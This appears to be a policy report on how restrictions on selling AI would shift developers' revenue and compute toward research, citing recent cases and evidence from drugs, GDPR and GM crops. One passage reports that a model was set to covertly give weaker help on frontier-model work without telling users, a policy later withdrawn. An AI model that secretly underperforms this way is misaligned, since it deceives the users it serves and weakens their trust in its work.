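A 14% loss would still be significant, because at $68 billion of yearly sales Anthropic would lose $9.5 billion, of which it would otherwise have kept about $6.3 billion after the costs of serving and selling its models. That is roughly a quarter of what its research compute now costs. Based on the earlier estimate of its purchase commitments, a permanent loss of this size would leave Anthropic about $10 billion short by the end of 2030, even after it had spent its savings and before counting staff pay.

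### Italy blocks ChatGPT, 2023

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing privacy law and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian visitors from ChatGPT, then restored access on 28 April after adding an age check and clearer privacy notices.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the work that more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Many of the programmers were probably back on ChatGPT within days, though some may have gone back to working without it.

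The study measured code rather than sales. OpenAI also had little revenue to lose in Italy, because it had started selling ChatGPT subscriptions less than two months before the ban. Programmers are unusually good at getting around a block, and a hospital or a bank would be less willing to try.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms that allowed use "for any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In early March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which required the US military to stop using its models and restricted defense contractors (Fortune, 2026). A federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation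 in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic's executives warned in court papers in March that the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Its revenue more than doubled in the following quarter. The company still warns in its prospectus that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute, but no one has published a measured loss.

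The growth doesn't prove that the designation was harmless, because demand for coding agents was rising so fast that a loss of several hundred million dollars would not show in the total. It is also unclear how much Anthropic earned from the government before the designation. The case is a poor guide to an industry-wide rule because the order restricted the use of only one company's product, and buyers could switch to its competitors. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day or so of Trump's order.

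### The export controls and the suspension of Fable 5, 2026

US export controls led Anthropic to suspend its best models last summer, although some accounts treat these as separate events. On Friday 12 June the government applied the controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which meant Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and customers regained access the next day. The order lasted 18 days, but press accounts range from two weeks to three.

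*Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government had already loosened the order in the last week of June, letting Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. In return, Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build such checks, they would lose fewer American customers under a similar order.

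Anthropic has not published how much revenue it lost. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day, so even switching off every model for 18 days would have cost about $2.3 billion, or somewhat more because sales were rising. The actual loss was probably a small part of that. Anthropic kept selling its older models, and it had published the safety report on Fable 5 only three days before the order, so few businesses can have come to rely on the new model. Most of those with urgent work probably went back to the model they had used the week before.

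All but the last few hours of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic grew fastest, so its timing does not match the slower growth in the third quarter. Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slowdown: customers disliked some of Anthropic's other models, Fable's data-retention terms put people off, OpenAI released a strong competitor, and business use may dip in summer. The suspension could have contributed by making customers wary, but the accounts give no way to separate its effect from the others.

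OpenAI provides a rough comparison. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split access into tiers. OpenAI's run rate still rose by more than 70 percent in the third quarter. Customers leaving Anthropic may explain part of that growth, and later releases certainly helped. During the standoff, cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue to the same kind of order. So far there is little sign of losses on that scale.

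### China's rules on human-like AI, 2026

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover products that imitate a person and hold emotional conversations with the user. The December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, step in when a user seemed at risk of self-harm, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents on their platforms.

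Nobody appears to have measured how this affected revenue. The two companies could be cautious because ByteDance earns its money mainly from advertising and Alibaba from shopping and cloud computing. Companions matter far more to MiniMax, a Shanghai developer whose companion apps, Talkie and Xingye, brought in about a third of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. But MiniMax made roughly 70 percent of its revenue outside mainland China, where the rules don't apply. Its accounts for the second half of 2026 may provide the first real measurement, although a change in exchange rates or a popular new video model could obscure the effect.

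### Where the customers go

Businesses differ a great deal in how well they can cope without an AI supplier. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer at the software firm Avantra, recalled in ITPro that teams prepared for any model to vanish "barely noticed" the loss of Fable 5, while everyone else scrambled. In a poll of 500 US executives by Zapier, an automation company, 47 percent expected their business to stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service the next day. Zapier makes its money connecting different vendors' software, so it benefits from that worry. The poll asked about an overnight loss, and many of the same businesses would find another supplier if they had six months' notice of a new law.

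Customers cut off by a ban could switch to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. They wouldn't need a seller's approval, and a regulator couldn't easily switch off the copies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends such models to governments as a hedge against American cut-offs, and notes that Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead in making them. Open-weight models are weaker at the hardest work. In a test by British and American government institutes, Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 steps of a 32-step simulated network attack on average, while the leading American models completed 28.5. The gap may be smaller for work such as writing reports or answering customers.

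The formula counts a customer who switches this way as having found another supplier, so it records no loss. But if a business runs a free model on its own machines, little or none of its spending reaches any frontier developer. For shrinking training budgets, that is almost as good as a lost sale. The user who worried the legislature is still using AI, though, possibly with fewer safeguards.

A foreign seller, by contrast, can spend the money on its own training. Linthicum suggested that foreign customers might move toward models made in their own countries, which China has and Europe mostly lacks. American companies could move restricted work to an office abroad and keep buying from the same American developer, which would lose only the cost of some paperwork.

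Employees are the hardest group to track. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. If a bank stops buying agents because of a new rule, some of its staff will pay $20 a month for a personal subscription and paste their work into it, so the developer will recover a little of the revenue from the large contract it lost. Others will use the free version, which earns the developer little or nothing and still uses its chips.

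## What developers do with computing power they cannot sell

A developer that loses customers to a deployment restriction still has the chips that served them, and it has usually paid for those chips or promised to. Researchers can use many of the same chips, so a restriction may at first speed up the research that its supporters wanted to slow.

### One pool of chips

According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic calls compute "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its prospectus and says that customers have consistently wanted more of it than the company had. When Anthropic announced a larger deal with Amazon in April 2026, it acknowledged that growth in users had hurt Claude's reliability at peak hours. When demand exceeds supply in this way, the chips used for experiments could instead be serving paying customers.

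Anthropic attributes its improved revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80 percent of its planned compute spending or had to pay it whether or not it used the capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

A developer owes rent on the chips it has under contract whether or not it uses them, so almost any use is better than leaving them idle. Before ordering more chips, it weighs their full price against what they will earn, and a smaller market lowers those earnings. A restriction on deployment therefore increases research compute by freeing chips already under contract and reduces it by discouraging new orders.

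### A worked example

A hypothetical developer has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve customers and 70 for research. A new rule cuts its sales by a third, so it needs only 20 units to serve its remaining customers and moves the other 10 to research. When some of its compute contracts expire at the end of the year, it gives up 25 units because its revenue has fallen.

| | Serving customers | Research | Total |
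|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| First year under the rule | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Second year, after a smaller purchase | 20 | 55 | 75 |

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes that the pace of progress rises with the square root of research compute. On that assumption, the developer moves 7 percent faster in the first year and gains about 25 days. In the second year it moves 11 percent slower and loses about 41 days, so it stays ahead of where it would have been without the restriction until roughly seven months into that year.

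Research compute is whatever customers leave over. If serving needs fall in line with sales, research therefore ends up with more than before as long as

**percentage cut in total compute < customers' share of compute × percentage fall in sales**

In the example, the right-hand side is 30 percent of 33 percent, or 10 percent, so the developer can give up as many as 10 units before research has less than it started with.

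Real developers are growing, so a cut usually means their compute grows by less. If this developer had planned to double its compute to 200 units and the rule leads it to stop at 150, its research compute still grows to 110 units, but it would have reached 140 without the rule. The shortfall is 21 percent, the same as in the table.

Anthropic used at most 27 percent of its compute to serve paying customers in the first half of 2026. A strict limit on agents, which by the earlier estimate would cost about 14 percent of revenue, would free a little under 4 percent of its chips and raise research compute by about 6 percent. A 4 percent cut in its total compute would cancel that gain. The gain would last only if Anthropic cut its compute purchases by no more than about a quarter of a percent for each percent of revenue it lost. A company that bases its purchases on expected revenue would probably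 cut them by more.

The extra research lasts longest at companies with long contracts or another source of money. Google, for instance, could keep ordering chips on schedule with its advertising profits, while a small developer that rents its chips by the month would have to cut back almost at once. The amount of extra research also depends on the share of a company's chips that serves customers. Anthropic's share was as high as 44 percent a year earlier, when the same percentage loss of sales would have freed a larger part of its chips.

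### Chips that would not move to research

The example assumes that every freed chip goes to research, which is too simple in several ways.

If Anthropic already has customers waiting for capacity, a rule that removes some customers may free no computing power, because the company would serve others in their place. Its revenue and research would not change until the rule removed more demand than the company was turning away. Anthropic has not said how much demand it turns away.

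The developer might also save money by ending its most expensive rentals, such as the short-notice compute that made up about half of Anthropic's bill in the third quarter. Its researchers would keep their chips, and it would lose less money than the earlier estimates suggest.

Some of the chips belong to partners, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which run Anthropic's models in their own data centers for their own customers. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, notes that a developer may lack operational control over such chips and so may be unable to reassign them to research. The cloud company would then decide how to use them and might rent them to another developer.

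Technical limits matter most for the largest training runs. Thousands of chips have to finish each step together, so when a cluster mixes chip models, the faster chips wait for the slower ones. According to Tom's Hardware, which cites a report from the investment firm Mirae Asset, xAI moved its main training work out of its mixed Colossus 1 cluster for this reason, and Anthropic has been using the cluster for inference.

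Most research does not need a single large cluster, because the final training run uses only about a tenth of research compute. Scattered chips can run small experiments and generate practice data, a form of inference in which a model attempts thousands of tasks and graders score the attempts.

Anthropic is probably better than most developers at moving work between chips. It spent years on software that assigns jobs to four families of chips across several clouds (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In a video for investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, co-founder Tom Brown said the company trains and serves Claude on all four. He also said its Mythos model got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, a job that used to take dozens of engineers months. Even so, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it could be left with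 infrastructure poorly suited to its needs.

A developer can also rent out computing power it does not need. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus clusters, told investors in May that it could use them for its own AI products while renting capacity to others. It had just agreed to rent some to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for $1.25 billion a month, according to a passage Willison quotes. If a restriction hit only one company, that company could rent its spare chips to an unaffected rival, whose researchers might use them. If it hit every developer at once, few would want to rent more.

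### Cheaper chips for anyone who trains

Weaker demand for inference also makes chips cheaper for training. Forlini quotes Anthropic's description of the compute market as "intensely competitive", with some of the world's richest technology companies bidding against Anthropic. A rule that cut everyone's sales would lower those bids.

Rental prices would probably fall only a little, because Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that frontier developers use 40 percent of all AI chips and use 30 percent of those to serve customers. A worldwide rule that cut this use by 14 percent would free about 1.7 percent of all AI chips. If rental prices fell by twice that percentage, Anthropic would save about $170 million a quarter on the $5 billion it spent on short-notice compute. The same rule would cost it about $1.6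 billion a quarter in lost margin on sales, more than nine times what it saved.

A laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing would get the discount on computing power without losing any sales. So would a foreign developer outside the rule's reach, if it could rent chips in the same market. Developers with long fixed-price contracts would not get the discount until they bought more computing power.

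Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (June 2026) adds two qualifications in a footnote about long slowdowns. The industry is already short of compute, so demand might fall and still exceed supply, in which case prices might barely move. Chipmakers also improve their products partly by producing in volume, so several years of weak demand would slow the improvement of chips, even if it made them cheaper at first.

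### Internal use in place of sales

A developer has a reason to build a model it is not allowed to sell, because its own engineers can use the model to write code, run experiments and design the next model.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a series of stages, from employees copying snippets out of chatbots to agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the last stage, "closing the loop", which has no date, agents could build and train new models themselves. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, closing the loop is the core of the business plan, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

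Brown gave investors a reason to want this when he described "compute multipliers", improvements that let a company train the same model with fewer chips. With a fourfold multiplier, 25 chips do the work of 100. He said the multipliers build on one another, and he expects Claude to eventually find them by itself. An agent that finds one is valuable to Anthropic even if customers aren't allowed to use it.

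Internal use has grown quickly even without restrictions on sales. According to an OpenAI chart described by Willison, the typical OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 a day in June and roughly $600 a day by late August. The August rate would come to about $150,000 over 250 working days.

If a limit on agents applied only to sales, developers could still use agents that work without approval at every step, while their customers could not. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, objected to a similar imbalance in June, after Anthropic had released its strongest models. He suggested the reverse: the laboratory with the top model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard does not want to slow AI down himself, but he thought people who do should accept this arrangement.

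Internal use does not bring in cash, however, unless the developer sells what its agents produce, such as software, which a rule on selling agents might not cover. Otherwise, the money has to come from permitted products, savings or investors who expect the rule to end. Better research is also worth less to a company that doubts it will ever be allowed to sell the results. There is reason to expect internal use to absorb spare chips for a time, but less reason to expect companies to buy new chips for it.

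Outsiders would meanwhile learn less. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it disclosed in a 319-page safety report that Claude would deliberately give less effective help with building frontier language models, without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers objected loudly and Anthropic withdrew the policy, as Willison recounts. They could object because Anthropic was releasing the models and had published a report about them.

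If a model is not released, independent testers cannot run their own trials, and users do not report failures or find ways around the safeguards. Employers do not discover which jobs the model can do, and legislators must rely on the developer's account. Many companies partly make up for this by voluntarily sharing information about their risks with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, for its report on the subject.

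Competitors would also learn less from withheld models, which some supporters of the restrictions would welcome. Developers can train a model on a stronger model's answers, a practice called distillation, but this is much harder when nobody outside the company can query the stronger model. Withholding models would therefore slow competitors more than the leading developer.

### A minimum share for customers

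In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and scenarios of AI development, proposed the opposite of a deployment restriction in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal would require frontier developers to use a minimum share of their compute, for example 70 percent, for outside customers. Another 25 percent would go to safety research that they must publish, and they could use the last 5 percent to make models more capable.

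The developer with 100 units would have to raise its customers' share from 30 units to 70, and capabilities research would drop from most of the other 70 units to 5. The developer could do this by cutting prices. With customers using more than twice as much compute, the price per unit could fall by 57 percent before revenue declined. Anthropic's unmet demand suggests there are customers for some of the extra capacity, though perhaps not all of it.

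The group wants this rule in force once AI can fully automate software engineering, though some members would start now. Members' median estimates for that automation fall between 2027 and 2030. The group ran the shares through its own forecasting model, assuming that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute would. Most of the resulting delay came while models were still relatively weak. The group considers this a defect because it wants the extra time later, when models are more dangerous.

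Gan's model estimates how much AI progress would slow if developers spent a smaller share of their compute on research. It starts from the group's example, in which 18 months pass between the automation of software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Gan assumes that half of all compute goes to capability research and that total compute doubles every six months. Halving the research share then adds only 4.1 months, because the growing stock of chips makes up much of the loss. Putting an effective share of 10 percent into Gan's formula gives a total of about 28 months. The starting figures are judgments, and Gan took several of them from the AI Futures Project, so the two models are not independent evidence.

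Gan also finds that whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research depends on how much the developer already spends on research. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at that level Gan finds that capability research is the cheaper source. That favors the AI Futures Project's approach over a deployment restriction, which takes compute from customers first.

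The rule depends on someone checking how companies use their chips. The AI Futures Project would give outside auditors roughly the access of a trusted employee, so they could confirm that compute listed as serving customers is used for that. It thinks harsh penalties, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might be enough on their own. One loophole is a friendly customer that uses the model to generate practice data and then sells the data back. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on their customers' conversations.

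Auditors would struggle to separate safety research from capability research, since much work is both. Companies would therefore have to publish the code and results of work counted toward the safety share. This would discourage them from including capability research, because they would fund all of it while competitors shared the benefit. Code that reveals how a model is built would be exempt from publication. The group would start the safety share at about 5 percent and raise it as the rules proved workable. Some weaknesses would remain. For example, staff could still make inference more efficient, and companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them. According to Gan, Anthropic spent about 6 percent of its research compute on safety in one week of 2026, so 25 percent of all compute would be a very large change.

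Setting the customer share at 100 percent would amount to a temporary pause, because developers would have to leave idle any chip that customers did not use. Another option in the proposal would let developers use a model for their own AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before the company's researchers did. The group recommends choosing either this rule or the compute shares, not both. It also expects a purely American slowdown to last a year or so at most, which is its estimate of how long China would need to catch up if the United States stopped.

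Requiring developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to customers could also make the argument for deployment restrictions hold. If the share counted only chips in use, a developer could run 5 units of capability research for every 70 that served customers. A ban that removed a third of its customers would then force it to cut that research by a third, and it could not use the idle chips to make up the difference. But it is hard to imagine a legislature both requiring companies to sell more AI and banning much of what they sell.

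### A cap and a tax on research

Calero would directly cap the compute each company could use for research and development in a year, and a tax would rise steeply as a company approached the cap. Small developers would pay no tax. A separate cap on the size of any single training run would stop a company from putting its whole allowance into one model. A company that convinced regulators it could handle faster progress safely would get a higher cap, which would give companies a commercial reason to do safety research.

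With a cap of 70 units, the developer in the example could not move its 10 spare units to research. It would have to rent them out, leave them idle or order fewer next time. With the tax alone, it could use the spare units for research but would pay the highest rate on each.

Calero would count all compute a company controls if the results benefit its research, including failed experiments. A regulator could check the figure by subtracting the compute used for inference from the company's total. A dishonest company would label some of its research as inference, which is also how it would cheat under the AI Futures Project's rule. A very large training run would be harder to disguise, which is one reason for the separate cap. Calero concedes that companies might split themselves up to multiply their allowances, and that caps would constrain the leading companies while letting others catch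 up.

Calero thinks a tax on AI use is better suited to addressing unemployment than catastrophic risks. He objects to a flat tax, such as a fixed charge on each fragment of text a model processes, because it would fall equally on AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them. He would tax more capable models at a higher rate, but only if the evidence showed that those models were the ones displacing workers. Even then, companies would switch to open-weight models on their own computers if the rate went too high.

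A flat tax on use has the same side effect as a ban, because it makes selling more expensive and leaves research untaxed. Calero accepts that reducing revenue would still slow capabilities progress somewhat, but he thinks the effect is too indirect to control.

### Whether the extra research would last

Defenders of deployment restrictions can reply that the extra research is temporary. If developers and investors expect a rule to last, developers will order fewer chips next time, and the extra research will end within a couple of years. Gan makes a similar point about the end of training, when a laboratory that cannot find a use for its freed compute "would eventually build less". If a legislature passed a rule 18 months before it took effect, developers could reduce their orders before they lost customers and would have fewer spare chips to give to researchers.

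This reply is convincing for chips that nobody has ordered yet. It is weaker for Anthropic's existing contracts, many of which would run for years after the sales were lost. It also depends on companies expecting the rule to be permanent. A company that expects a repeal in two years has a good reason to keep its chips and use the time to build a better product.

Anthropic is now a public company, so analysts can use its accounts to test the defenders' reply. If a restriction sends chips to research, the cost of serving customers will fall while the total compute bill stays about the same. If the defenders are right, new purchase commitments will then shrink over the next year or two, by a larger percentage than the share of chips that customers freed. Commitments could also shrink for other reasons, such as a general slowdown in demand, so the test would need a comparison with a developer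 the rule doesn't cover.

The closest thing to a test so far is last summer's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic signed about $245 billion in new minimum commitments, including leases, between the end of June, when the government lifted the order, and the filing of the prospectus in October. The purchases show only that a brief restriction on two models did not stop Anthropic from buying, which defenders of a permanent rule would also have predicted.

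## What happened to research when other industries lost markets

No AI developer has yet lost a large part of its market for years, so nobody can directly measure how such a loss would affect its research. Similar cases exist in other industries. Governments have enlarged and shrunk the market for drugs, kept genetically modified crops out of European fields, banned airliners from flying faster than sound over land, and taken a company's driverless cars off the road. Economists have measured the effect on research in some of these cases, and in the others it is at least possible to trace where the research went.

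### The elasticity of innovation

Economists measure the response by the elasticity of innovation to market size, which is the percentage change in research, or in new products, that follows a 1 percent change in expected sales. If drug makers expect to sell 10 percent less arthritis medicine and then launch 5 percent fewer arthritis drugs, the elasticity is 0.5. An elasticity of zero means research doesn't change with expected sales, and an elasticity above 1 means research falls by a larger percentage than sales do.

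Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025), in *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review of the drug studies, start from a model that the economist William Nordhaus published in 1969. A company adds to its research budget until

**extra chance of success from the last dollar × discounted profit from success = cost of raising that dollar**

Each research dollar adds less to the chance of success than the one before. If a company expects smaller profits, it has to cut its research budget until the expected return on the last dollar again matches its cost. Losing current sales can also hurt research, because a company with less of its own money must turn to lenders and shareholders, whose money usually costs more. The case for restricting AI sales relies on both effects.

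Profits can also fall faster than sales. Suppose a drug costs $20 to make and sells for $100. If a government caps the price at $20 and patients buy as much as before, sales fall by 80 percent and profit by 100 percent. No company would develop another such drug, so the elasticity of research with respect to sales is 1.25.

### What the drug studies found

Sales and research influence each other, which makes the effect of sales on research hard to isolate. A good new drug creates its own market, so a disease with many new drugs will have high sales even if sales never influenced research. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by using the aging of the American baby boom, which drug companies did not cause. They worked out which age groups used each category of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how changes in the population's age and income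 alone would have changed the size of each market between 1970 and 2000. The potential market shrank for drugs used by the young and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged, and approvals of new drugs moved the same way. A 1 percent larger potential market led to 4 to 6 percent more drugs with a new active ingredient.

Those figures overstate the effect of sales, because actual sales rose about 4 percent for each 1 percent rise in the potential market. Measured against actual sales, the elasticity is about 1 to 1.5. Approvals of these drugs tracked both the current size of the market and its size five years later. Since a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that companies respond to market changes they expect 10 to 20 years ahead.

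*Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) studied three US policies that made vaccines more profitable. In 1986, a new fund shielded makers of some childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991, federal health officials recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, began to pay for flu shots in full. Finkelstein compared the six diseases affected by these policies with unaffected diseases. Companies started about 2.5 times as many clinical trials for the affected diseases. Each extra dollar of expected yearly sales drew about 6 cents of yearly investment.

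She found no effect on animal trials or patents, the earlier and cheaper stages of research. Her data on those stages were much poorer, so this is weak evidence that they don't respond. If AI worked the same way, a smaller market would lead developers to cut their most expensive training runs before it reduced their new ideas.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales in 14 countries and predicted the size of each disease's market from deaths and national income. They estimated an elasticity of only 0.23, so a market 10 percent larger brought 2.3 percent more new drugs. By their estimate, one additional drug required about $2.5 billion in extra revenue.

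A study by Margaret Blume-Kohout and Neeraj Sood, which Filson and colleagues review, gives the strongest support to the view that expectations matter. Congress voted in 2003 to add prescription drug coverage to Medicare starting in 2006. In 2004 and 2005, before the coverage began, companies put 26 percent more drugs than expected into first trials on people. By 2008 to 2010, the increase was 51 percent.

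| What changed the market | What the researchers counted | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Aging of the US population, 1970–2000 | Drugs with a new active ingredient | 1 to 1.5 |
| Medicare drug coverage | First trials on people | 2.4 to 4.7, in the short run |
| Deaths and income across 14 countries | New drugs worldwide | 0.23 |
| Simulated US price cuts of 10–25 percent | First trials on people | about 0.6 |
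| Simulated US price cuts of 40–50 percent | First trials on people | about 1.4 |
| Simulated profit cut for the best-selling drugs | New drugs in the third decade | about 0.45 |

The last three rows come from computer models of how companies choose projects. The final row is the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, which Filson and colleagues think is too low because the office assumes that a smaller market does not affect research before human trials.

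### Why the estimates differ so much

The estimates differ partly because some count trials, which are an input to research, and others count approved drugs, which are an output. Dubois and colleagues point out that companies could start many more trials in a bigger market while a smaller share of them led to approved drugs. Their estimate of 0.23 is also based on worldwide sales, but companies earn most of their profit in the United States, where prices are higher. Filson and colleagues convert it to between 0.23 and 0.58 for US sales.

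The number is also unstable when a market starts from almost nothing. Vaccination against hepatitis B rose from about zero to 90 percent of infants, an effectively infinite percentage increase. Filson and colleagues instead measured changes against the midpoint between the old and new levels. From Finkelstein's data they got 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu, and a gap that large is a good reason not to use either figure.

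In a model that Filson published in 2012, the number of drug research programs almost triples after every country abandons price controls. It then settles about 50 percent above its starting level, because companies foresee competition from the new drugs. A lost market could have the opposite effect, with a steep cut in research at first and a partial recovery later as the remaining companies face fewer rivals.

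The size of the loss and the difficulty of entering the industry matter most for AI. The table suggests that large cuts have a more than proportional effect. But where only a few companies have the know-how to compete, their profits may be so high that all their projects remain worth doing after a modest cut, making the elasticity close to zero. Frontier AI has few developers, but Anthropic was making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no current profit to absorb a cut, only the profits its investors expect.

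Filson and colleagues settle on a long-run elasticity of 0.25 to 1.5. The range depends partly on their judgment about which studies to adjust and in which direction, but every study they consider credible finds that research falls when sales do. At those elasticities, the 14 percent revenue loss estimated earlier for strict approval rules on agents would reduce AI research by 3.5 to 21 percent. If Anthropic instead took the entire lost margin out of research compute, the cut would be about 24 percent, an elasticity of 1.7. Drug companies seem to spread such losses across more of their spending.

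There are two reasons to treat the range as too high for AI. First, most of the statistical studies compare groups of drugs over the same years. If a company moves its chemists from contraceptives to Alzheimer's disease because the population is aging, this method counts the move as a response to market size, although total research has not changed. Second, the evidence comes mostly from markets that grew, and nobody has shown that companies cut staff as readily when a market shrinks as they hire when it grows.

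Lower prices do not always shrink a market. China's government negotiated steep price cuts on new drugs in exchange for covering them under public insurance. In *Expected Insurance Coverage and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared drugs with vaccines, which the policy did not cover, and found that the policy added 0.56 clinical trials per disease per year. A safety rule that persuaded cautious hospitals and banks to buy AI could likewise leave developers with more money for research.

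### Rules that raise the cost of doing business

Many deployment restrictions would make selling more expensive without closing a market. French labor law offers a test, because firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and other costly arrangements. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) found in *The impact of regulation on innovation* that the share of firms producing patents drops sharply just below 50 employees. When foreign demand for their products grew, firms generally innovated more, but those just under the threshold, which growth would have brought under the rules, responded much less.

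Aghion and colleagues estimate that France's rules for firms with 50 or more employees work like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and reduce French innovation by 5.7 percent. That is a large response to a small burden, but they found that the loss was confined to incremental patents, so it offers little encouragement to supporters of restrictions. A firm that is going to cross the threshold wants an invention good enough to carry it well past 50 employees, so it still pursues major inventions.

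The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and raised costs for any company handling personal data. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman measured the effect on young technology firms in *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021). The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), reports that European firms closed 26.1 percent fewer venture deals a month relative to American ones. For firms that depended heavily on data, the drop was about 31 percent.

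Most of the retreat seems to have been by foreign investors. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarizes a later study in which European deals led by American investors fell by 21 percent and the money in them by 13 percent, with no statistically significant fall among European investors. The Americans' retreat eased over time. The current version of that study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), compares more and less data-reliant industries on both sides of the Atlantic and finds a 19.2 percent relative decline in rounds with American investors and no European ones.

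These figures are all relative, so they don't show whether money disappeared or moved. If an American fund invests in a company in Austin instead of one in Berlin, the gap between Europe and America widens by two deals, but the world total stays the same. That shift doesn't help someone who wants to slow a technology everywhere.

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store and attributed the exit of about a third of them to GDPR. The number of new apps entering the store fell by half. A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) objected that the study had no control group and left out a key variable, so it probably overstated the exits. A count of apps is also a poor guide to the frontier of any technology, because it treats a flashlight app as equal to a new kind of map.

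### Genetically modified crops in Europe

The European Union stopped approving genetically modified crops for planting after October 1998. In 1999 it put new applications on hold until it had a new legal framework, according to *Europe sees sharp decline in GMO research* (Mitchell, 2003). Field trials, in which researchers grow experimental plants outdoors, fell sharply. Mitchell cites a European Commission investigation that found an 87 percent drop, while Scott, in *Dramatic reduction in GM crop trials*, cites a report prepared for the Commission that put the drop at almost 80 percent.

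Field trials needed their own permits, and Scott names the legal confusion around developing the crops as an important reason for the drop. So the collapse came partly from direct restrictions on research, not only from the loss of the market. Companies that wanted to run trials in Europe also faced hostile neighbors and protesters who tore up plants.

Research on genetically modified crops mostly moved out of Europe. Bionity's *Dramatic fall in EU genetically modified organism research, says report* describes small European companies scaling down while large ones continued their research and sales abroad. Farmers around the world planted 58.7 million hectares of the crops in 2002, 12 percent more than the year before, and about 190 million by 2019. Europe kept importing modified soybeans for animal feed, so foreign developers kept part of the European market even though European farmers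 could not grow the crops.

Mitchell quoted Joyce Tait, a researcher at Edinburgh University, who predicted in 2003 that multinationals would probably not keep their research headquarters in a region where they saw no market. She was right. In January 2012 the German chemical company BASF announced that it was moving the headquarters of its plant science division to North Carolina and closing two smaller sites in Germany and Sweden, according to DW's *Giving in?* (2012). It blamed a lack of acceptance among European consumers, farmers and politicians. Some of the research stayed in Europe. Potato Business' *BASF to concentrate plant biotechnology activities on main markets in America* lists Ghent, Berlin and Raleigh as the three main research sites. BASF dropped only the products meant solely for European fields.

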